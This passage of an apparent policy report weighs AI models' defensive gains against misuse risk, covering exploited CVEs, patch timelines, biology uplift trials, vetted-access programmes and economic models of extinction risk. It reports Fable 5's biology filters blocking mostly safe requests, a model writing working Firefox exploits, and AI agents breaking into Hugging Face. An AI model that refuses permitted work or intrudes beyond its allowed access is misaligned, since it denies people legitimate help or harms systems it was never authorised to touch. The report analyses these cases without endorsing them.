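VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers have exploited two of them, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low exploitation rate could mean that nobody would have attacked the rest, or that fixes arrived before attackers did, as the project intends, and the data doesn't show which. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, as KIberblick notes, though its individual figures are accurate.

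### Time to patch and time to exploit

Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner, while defenders are taking longer to patch them. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which Tenable (2026) summarises, found that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches, more often than by any other route.

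The gap between the two medians shrank from 88 days to 37, but the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different flaws and periods. The comparison also makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because half of all patches take longer than the median, and Garrity found that attackers had begun using 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, when few users could have installed a patch. The magazine *Infosecurity* reported in October that the credit rating agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

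More reassuringly, VulnCheck found that about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. If AI had been turning new disclosures into attacks on a large scale by June, that number should have grown along with the CVE count.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from 29 October in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model used security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet shipped to users.

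On 8 November, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free health records system that by its own estimate serves 100,000 medical providers. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that within 24 hours attackers were using five of them against decoy systems that VulnCheck had set up in seven countries. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. These attacks harmed no patients and came from only 12 internet addresses, but a clinic that took the median 43 days to patch would have been exposed for about six weeks. None of the OpenEMR flaws appears on the US government's list, so that list misses some attacks.

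### October 2026

Several critical software flaws were disclosed in October, including some in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, and one nicknamed PHP2Shell. Some commentators called the month "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) and cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. At the end of the month, Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions.

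The month's events are weak evidence for or against net harm. A wave of disclosures partly reflects defensive work, since someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. Lambert warns that cryptocurrency firms have a long history of thefts, so a theft from one of them is weak evidence that AI is causing new harm. The Binance case would count towards gross harm only if investigators showed that the thieves had needed AI.

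### What a regulator could subtract today

As a crude estimate, if attackers would have used 1.4% of the 629 Glasswing flaws with released fixes, those fixes averted attacks on about nine flaws. That is about 2% of the 495 newly exploited flaws VulnCheck listed in six months. Applying the same rate to Microsoft's October release, counting only the roughly 1,300 fixes above its former monthly average, gives about 18 flaws.

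These estimates could be too low. Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws, and it searches software that many other programs depend on. Attackers with AI may also find far more flaws than attackers did when VulnCheck calculated its ratio. The estimates could also be too high, because they assume that every user installed the fix in time and credit AI with fixes that maintainers might have made anyway. Converting them to dollars would require an average loss per exploited flaw, which the lists do not contain. A regulator could not responsibly compare them with the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

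The defensive gain with the clearest value comes from a single case. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Estimating net harm requires records like this, which identify an attack in progress, the sum involved and the outcome.

The public record also leaves out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. KIberblick points out that Microsoft or Cisco can patch a flaw without announcing who or what found it. The amount of harm prevented is therefore probably well above what the public record supports, but a company that asks a regulator to subtract it from misuse risk would have to open its records.

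### Access for vetted defenders

Companies have opened two main routes for defenders to use these models more fully. One is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which works by invitation. Its first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations.

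The partners' results are uneven but substantial. Anthropic said in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. devtake reports that version 150 of Firefox shipped with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before Glasswing, an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

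Firefox is a favourable case, because Mozilla has paid staff and can send updates straight to its users. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic's scanning service accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure or user security. It is meant for those that can already keep up with verified reports (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026), so projects with the least capacity benefit least from it.

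OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is broader. Since February 2026, individuals have been able to qualify by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for their teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that people who also show they work in cyber defence can reach higher tiers that include GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI may limit that model for customers whose use it cannot see, such as those who do not let OpenAI keep their data.

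*Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*, a summary of an OpenAI post, says the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also says that Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that checks code and proposes fixes, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. "Contributed to" could mean anything from finding a flaw to tidying up the patch, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the tool helped.

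OpenAI defends this breadth in an action plan from April. According to TechInformed, OpenAI wants to give advanced models to trusted defenders under tighter controls instead of restricting them to a small approved group. It intends to add government bodies, small providers of critical infrastructure, and companies that protect many customers at once. Those companies could do the most for organisations that are slow to patch. Wider access also gives criminals more chances to pass as defenders, so the account should include how often that happens.

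### Broad access, open models and the defenders' window

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that closed models should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before release. Attackers already have open models a few months behind the best, and they avoid closed ones because the provider may be watching. He therefore expects restrictions on a closed model to greatly hinder defenders while having little effect on attackers.

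He also wants American companies to release stronger open models. He grants that this would help attackers, but thinks it would be more dangerous for much of the democratic world's software to run on models under Chinese influence. The net-harm rule does not cover the benefit of reducing that reliance.

Saxe's point about closed models is persuasive so long as the gap between open and closed models stays short. His argument that defenders have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, because they are already losing, is weaker. Organisations had a strong motive to patch quickly too, yet the median time rose to 43 days. Saxe also says that a skilled team can already break into any organisation it chooses. That suggests AI adds little to what the best attackers can do, but it does not apply to less skilled attackers, who worry Murphy and Stone most.

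Lambert had made a similar case in early October, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos as an open model in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached the same level, and said there was little public sign of new harm more than a month after its release. Since the October disclosures, he largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still thinks harm requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, an attacker with a working browser exploit must also get people to visit a particular website.

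Lambert's test came too early to show much. If attackers typically take 80 days to start using a published flaw, one would expect a quiet first month after a model's release whether or not the model was dangerous.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in a post called "The Defender's Window" that models can now automate parts of real attacks, that open models are only months behind, and that defenders should use this limited time to get ahead. In *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*, the security company 7AI found the argument harder to accept from a company whose own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

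Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber ability, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, using older open models and its own tests. If attackers wait six to seven months on average, Commey's formula for a one-year defender-first period gives the chosen defenders a 55% to 58% chance of being ready first.

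If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders on 7 April lasted about five months. By early September, maintainers of open-source projects had released fixes for 421 of the 26,153 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Partners with their own engineers and update systems did much better. Volunteer projects would benefit more from extra people to check reports and write patches than from a longer head start. Curl's maintainers could no longer keep up, so in late October they began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where attackers can also read the reports.

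## Evidence from biology

Defensive gains reach people more slowly in biology than in software, because a vaccine needs months of testing and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. Faster vaccine and drug design might still offset a higher chance of deliberate outbreaks.

### The break-even point

Under the net-harm rule, the harm to compare is the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak times the deaths it would cause. If AI multiplies that chance by k, better medicine must cut the deaths per outbreak by a fraction of at least 1 − 1/k to keep the expected total from rising. Medicine must therefore prevent half the deaths if AI doubles the chance, and 29% of them if AI raises it by 40%.

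Faster vaccines also help against natural pandemics, so a smaller improvement can offset the added risk of misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and a deliberate one 0.1%, and that either would kill 10 million people. Expected deaths are then 210,000 a year. If AI doubles the chance of a deliberate pandemic, the total rises to 220,000, and cutting deaths from every pandemic by about 4.5% would bring it back to 210,000.

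The calculation looks worse if attackers would choose a deadlier pathogen than nature usually produces. If a deliberate pandemic would kill 200 million people, doubling its chance raises expected deaths from 400,000 to 600,000 a year, and medicine would have to prevent a third of all pandemic deaths to offset the increase. A regulator also has to decide whether deaths from natural pandemics are the same kind of harm as deaths from an attack. If they are not, medicine would have to halve deaths from attacks in both examples.

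### Where the time went in 2020

A countermeasure goes through five stages: detecting the disease, designing the vaccine or drug, testing it in people, manufacturing it and delivering it. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna got a vaccine authorised 342 days later.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
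| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and American authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

The table has no row for manufacturing because the US government paid for doses before the trial results were in. If AI had made the first two steps instantaneous, the vaccine would have been ready on 14 October, 19% sooner. Design took so little time because researchers had already spent years studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. AI could save far more time on a disease without that earlier research.

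The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic pathogen. Meeting this target, called the 100 Days Mission, would mean cutting 242 days from Moderna's timetable, and at most 65 of those could come from the steps before trials. The plan therefore depends on work done in advance, such as prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and networks of hospitals ready to run trials.

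Shorter trials also risk missing rare injuries. Moderna gave its vaccine to about 15,000 volunteers in its large trial. If the vaccine had injured one person in 10,000, roughly the rate for RotaShield, the trial would have produced only one or two cases, and a smaller one would probably have produced none.

### What a month of delay costs

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the disease to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Based on reported deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths, an average of 1.2 million a month, in the year after the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020.

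A month's delay would probably have lost more lives than were saved in an average month, because few people were protected at first. If the number of deaths averted rose steadily from month to month, starting a month later would have lost the last and largest monthly total of that year, about 2.2 million lives.

A vaccine that arrives a month early saves fewer lives than are lost when it arrives a month late. Multiplying 1.2 million lives a month by the eight months that the 100 Days Mission would save gives 9.6 million lives. But an earlier vaccine cannot save more people than died, and countries had reported only 3.8 million deaths by June 2021 (Amaku, Covas and colleagues, 2021, *Modelling the impact of delaying vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 assuming unlimited vaccine supply*) and fewer than six million by the end of that year.

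If a month saved in a pandemic that would kill 10 million people prevented 1.2 million deaths, it would cut deaths by 12%. In the invented example, that is more than the 4.5% reduction needed if deliberate and natural pandemics are equally deadly, but much less than the one-third reduction needed if the deliberate one kills 200 million people.

Vaccines also have to reach people. Watson and colleagues note that supply shortfalls caused the world to miss two international programmes' targets of vaccinating 20% and 40% of the population by the end of 2021. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* (Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues, 2022) describes how political divisions delayed the start of vaccination in Brazil. Using AI to design a vaccine faster would not have solved either problem.

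### What AI has shortened so far

The published gains are mostly in design and in the laboratory work that comes before clinical trials. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had raised the efficiency of a standard DNA-copying method 79-fold over several rounds of experiments with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. Scientists use the method in much of protein engineering. The gain does not make a drug project 79 times faster, because copying DNA is one step among many and often not the slowest.

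Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes experiments in which its model reduced the time and computing expertise needed to design proteins. Anthropic adds that results in the life sciences are more complex and expensive to verify than results in mathematics, where AI has advanced faster. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that proteins designed by AI often don't work as intended. Researchers still save time, because testing many AI designs is much quicker than producing designs by hand.

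Models trained for biology do somewhat better than general ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model built for drug discovery and related research. The model scored 63.2% on a test of how changes to real laboratory procedures affect their results, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, the general model it came from. OpenAI did not estimate how many weeks this improvement would save.

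There is less evidence about detection. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve threat detection and crisis response, but also to help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. Their paper is a research agenda drawn from five workshops and does not measure these effects.

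A fair estimate of AI's help with vaccines would therefore credit it with saving some of the 65 days before trials, and with a larger benefit for diseases that nobody yet knows how to vaccinate against. Crediting it with more would require evidence that AI shortens trials or manufacturing.

### What novices gain in the laboratory

Models do very well on written tests of biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by a senior researcher on a later laboratory trial. It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work.

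The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology is a trial run by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous topics. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus.

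Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI making completion anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its biggest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that difference could have been due to chance.

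Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using models of the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The sample was small, everyone knew which group they were in,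 and a few participants found some of the questions posted online, but the effect is too large for these flaws to explain easily.

The two results are consistent if a beginner's main obstacle is now a lack of manual skill rather than a lack of knowledge. AI would then help an attacker far more with planning than with the physical stages. Legitimate beginners face the same limit, so a student in a vaccine laboratory probably gained about as little from a mid-2025 model as the participants in Active Site's trial did.

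Estimating how laboratory skill affects the risk of outbreaks requires judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold gain in a repeat of the trial to a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site estimated a 1.4-fold gain, and even the top of its range is well below five. By the forecasters' reasoning, mid-2025 models had not doubled the chance of an outbreak, at least not by helping novices. The forecasters' estimates converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but this agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate.

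Much stronger models have come out since. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and significantly help a malicious user. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help on tasks useful for both medicine and weapons, though it still needed human judgment. Bengio and colleagues describe an unsettled debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more efficient. Active Site tested only novices, so its result cannot settle that debate.

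The danger from trained teams is also the hardest to test. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new biological or chemical weapon. In a review, the group MCNAIR points out that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people saw the model fail to give good strategic judgment and original ideas. Such exercises are slow and hard to repeat for every release.

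### The claim that biology favours attackers

Many people doubt that faster medicine can offset easier attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, argues that attackers have the advantage because cures take longer to develop than threats do, and pathogens multiply in the meantime. If infections double every week, a four-week delay in delivering a vaccine allows them to grow 16-fold. The paper recommends spreading technologies that favour defence widely and restricting those that could enable a catastrophic attack.

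To support the claim that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Casey Aveggio and three co-authors, RAND, August 2025). Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the study's argument, which compares attackers and defenders in five respects.

Four of the five factors favour attackers. Pathogens spread faster than defenders can test and distribute vaccines. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defence costs billions and needs continuous funding. An attacker can pick any one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an altered one, while defenders must prepare for all of them. Attackers can fail and try again, but one defensive failure could be catastrophic. The fifth factor favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories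 and open access to science.

This is a qualitative argument about biology in general, and Turner notes that the study does not focus on AI. It gives good reason to think defenders are behind today, but weighing a model's benefits against its misuse risk requires knowing how much that model helps each side. Defenders could be far behind and still gain more than attackers from the next model.

Comparing failures also makes the defenders' position look worse than it is. An attacker who fails may be arrested before trying again, and an outbreak that gets past one defence can still meet others, such as isolation, drugs and vaccines. Some defences would work against many pathogens, which would reduce the attacker's advantage of choosing the weapon. Turner suggests air disinfection, rapid tests and quicker approval of vaccines, along with controls on who can order synthetic DNA. EA Crux Project's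 *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, suggests that such technologies may eventually give defence the advantage, after a transition period. Few of these defences depend on making the most capable AI models available to everyone.

### Deaths from natural disease

Natural disease has killed far more people than biological attacks. Japan's biological attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s killed at least thousands of people, and no biological attack since has killed nearly as many. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. According to *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, vaccines given between 2000 and 2030 against ten diseases, including measles and hepatitis B, will prevent about 97 million deaths in those countries, or about 3.1 million for each year of vaccination.

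If AI made vaccination 1% more effective, it would save about 31,000 more lives a year. That equals the expected annual deaths from an attack that would kill 31 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If AI also speeds up biologists' work on cancer, malaria and heart disease, the health gains could be many times larger than any gains from using AI to defend against attacks.

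This is a strong reply to the gross-harm rule, but using it to justify open release has two problems. First, the record of past attacks comes from a time when few people had the skill to make a dangerous pathogen, so it is a poor guide if AI changes that. Second, estimates of the new risk could differ as widely as they did for gain-of-function research.

Most of the gains also do not require unrestricted access. A developer can help ten thousand people with drug research through a vetted programme and refuse everyone else. Only the benefits that vetted access fails to deliver should then be weighed against the risk of open release. These include the work of researchers who do not qualify, give up on the application, or live in a country the programme does not cover.

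### Exemptions for vetted biologists

Some requests are hard to classify as medicine or weapons work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. When Anthropic released its strongest model in June 2026, it therefore offered two versions, according to the system card. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 was the restricted version.

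At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports user complaints that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic defended the filters, saying that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

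On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the requests it had rerouted for two months were safe to answer. Health questions and clinical work benefited most. Fable 5 still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

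Scientists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its models, including Mythos, with looser safeguards for biology. The company has also worked with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life sciences research, and says in its announcement on support for scientists that the first participants have enrolled. It says in the same announcement that biologists and chemists on its plans for academic laboratories would be limited for now to the weaker Opus models.

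OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June 2026 to approved organisations only. It trained the model not to refuse advanced biology questions, though the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI relies on checking applicants' identity, purpose and security, on monitoring their use, and on its right to withdraw access, rather than on filters that block answers in real time. OpenAI says that government bodies working on biodefence have a separate route to access, and that a programme called Rosalind Biodefense is open to trusted developers of defensive tools.

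This arrangement removes most of the obstacles for approved scientists, but it relies much more on vetting. A dishonest employee of an approved laboratory would face fewer automatic barriers than an ordinary user of Fable 5. OpenAI requires customers to limit access to staff who need it and to guard against insider threats, so the safeguards depend partly on each customer's own security.

The harm from blocking legitimate work is still mostly unmeasured. Anthropic's 85% figure is based on a count of rerouted requests and doesn't measure how much worse the weaker fallback model's answers were or how long projects took as a result. To illustrate with invented figures, if Fable 5 would have made a drug team 20% faster than the fallback model did, two months of blocking set the team back about 12 days. If the drug will save 10,000 lives a year and patients get it 12 days later, the delay would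 lead to about 330 more deaths. If the trials would have started on the same day anyway, the lost days would cause no additional deaths.

Developers' records would provide better figures, such as how many biologists apply for vetted access, how long they wait and how many are turned down. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, which mixes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology questions, could measure how often requests to each model are wrongly blocked.

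Restricting chatbots also leaves other AI tools unrestricted. According to Bengio and colleagues, one survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another study judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that nearly two-thirds of these were fully open source. Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposes large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with the most easily misused datasets reserved for legitimate scientists. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so these limits would mainly affect universities and research institutes, which have usually made their data public.

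## Weighing widespread gains against rare catastrophes

The net-benefit rule subtracts deaths from economic gains, so a regulator applying it has to put a monetary value on a death and estimate the gains that a capability limit would prevent. Those gains are much smaller than the total value of AI. Even with both figures, it is hard to decide whether many small gains can make up for a small chance of mass death.

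### The value of a statistical life

Regulators value preventing a death by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life, and it is a poor guide to what anyone would accept in return for a large risk.

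The US health department sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The US transport department uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, gives $8.5 million for the United States and a worldwide average of $2.7 million in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*. The figures rise with income because richer people can pay more for safety.

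The choice between a national and a worldwide figure matters most for AI. A thousand deaths count as a loss of $14.1 billion at the American figure and $2.7 billion at the global one. The OECD normally recommends a different value for each country, but it accepts a single value for policies that affect many countries at once, such as those on air pollution and climate. Misuse of an AI model also crosses borders. With national values, an outbreak would count as a smaller loss if it killed people in poor countries, which is a moral problem as well as a technical one.

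Some regulators doubt that such prices are accurate enough to use. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing fine soot and ozone, arguing that its earlier practice had given the public false precision. But if analysts price only the costs or only the benefits, readers tend to treat the other side as zero, so giving a wide range of values is more honest than giving none.

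### Gains that depend on the restricted capability

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month. The estimate leaves out gains to businesses, and many more people use AI now.

A capability limit would remove only a small part of this value. People would still use the model to write letters, plan trips and fix spreadsheets if it refused advanced questions about viruses. Suppose, to use invented shares, that 2% of the value depends on requests that the safeguards block, and that access for vetted users restores three-quarters of it. The limit then costs consumers $485 million a year. At $14.1 million per death, it is worth keeping if it prevents more than about 34 expected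 deaths a year. An analyst who mistakenly counted the whole $97 billion as the cost of the limit would keep it only if it prevented more than about 6,900.

Delaying a model can lose more value than narrowly restricting it, because everyone goes without the improvement in every kind of use. If a new model is worth 10% more to consumers than the old one, a three-month delay costs about $2.4 billion, equivalent to 172 deaths. Anthropic avoided such a delay with Fable 5 by accepting crude biology filters.

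Thirty-four expected deaths a year is the average toll of a one in 29,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. If lost gains to science and business made the harm from the limit a hundred times larger, the break-even chance would be about one in 290. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of such an attack well enough to be sure whether it is above or below either figure.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

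Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied a much larger version of this trade in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

One more year of AI gives each person extra consumption worth g times a year's consumption. It costs each person δ times the value of a year of life. Let v(c) be that value, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c. Society should continue as long as the cost is no larger than the gain:

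δ × v(c) ≤ g

Society should stop running the AI when v(c) reaches g/δ, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the annual risk of extinction. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v(c), the ratio of the two, is about 6 today. He sets g at 10%, five times the normal American growth rate, and tries two values of δ that he calls completely made up. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, and society should never start. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6%, and society should run the AI until growing wealth has raised v(c) to 10.

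In Jones's model, how long society runs the AI before stopping depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts a chance of about 2%.

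The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, a year of life today scores 6 and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7, so someone who gambles on the AI can gain at most one point but can lose all six.

Jones's fuller model makes the extinction risk a single event that happens when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The cutoff is the largest risk worth taking:

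cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI, if everyone survives)

Jones also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and another that halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
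| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction, or one in 14. It would raise wellbeing by one point, to a ceiling of seven, and ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting for the future. Lower mortality has a far bigger effect because it is, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as extinction, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

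Giving more weight to the future can push the cutoff either way. Jones considers an AI that brings infinite wealth, with γ at 2, and lowers the discount rate until later years count for almost as much as the present. If AI does nothing for mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

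These cutoffs allow too much risk to be used for setting a capability limit, because Jones compares all the gains from a transformative AI with going without it, and a limit gives up much less. If an unrestricted capability would raise consumption permanently by 0.1%, the same reasoning justifies a one-off extinction risk of about 0.1% divided by 6, or one in 6,000. If vetted access would deliver three-quarters of the gain without the risk, the acceptable risk from unrestricted access falls to one in 24,000. The large allowance for longer lives also applies only to the medical progress that the limit would prevent.

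People in poor countries would be more willing to take the gamble. With γ at 2, v(c) is about 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, compared with 6 for the average American. At a 2% annual risk, Americans would not start, while a country with half their consumption would continue until its consumption had risen by about 70%. Extinction would affect everyone, so one group's choice would put the other at risk.

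Jones lists two omissions from the model that favour caution. Spending on safety may lower the risk, in which case it can be better to wait until further safety work no longer helps. The model also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, which many people would not.

### Waiting when a release is irreversible

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible project can be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Their example was the development of wild land, which can't be undone if better information later shows it was a mistake. Waiting keeps the choice open, and a comparison of expected benefits and costs leaves out the value of doing so.

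Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would bring gains of $2 billion a year for two years, with a 10% chance that misuse costs $15 billion a year and a 90% chance that it costs nothing. Expected harm is $1.5 billion a year, so immediate release has an expected net value of $0.5 billion a year, or $1 billion in all, and passes the net-benefit rule.

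If a year of testing would show whether the model is harmless, the developer can wait and release it only if it is. Waiting gives up the first year's benefits but leaves a 90% chance of gaining $2 billion in the second year, which is worth $1.8 billion. The developer should wait, even though immediate release looked worthwhile.

The answer changes if the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it. In that case, releasing now earns the expected $0.5 billion in the first year and $1.8 billion in the second, or $2.3 billion in total. But withdrawal limits only future harm, so closing access after an engineered virus has escaped can't undo the outbreak.

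*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In the model, many sectors can adopt a new technology, and society learns over time how much damage it does. Optimal adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Jones summarises the result as a case for delay when the damage is partly irreversible.

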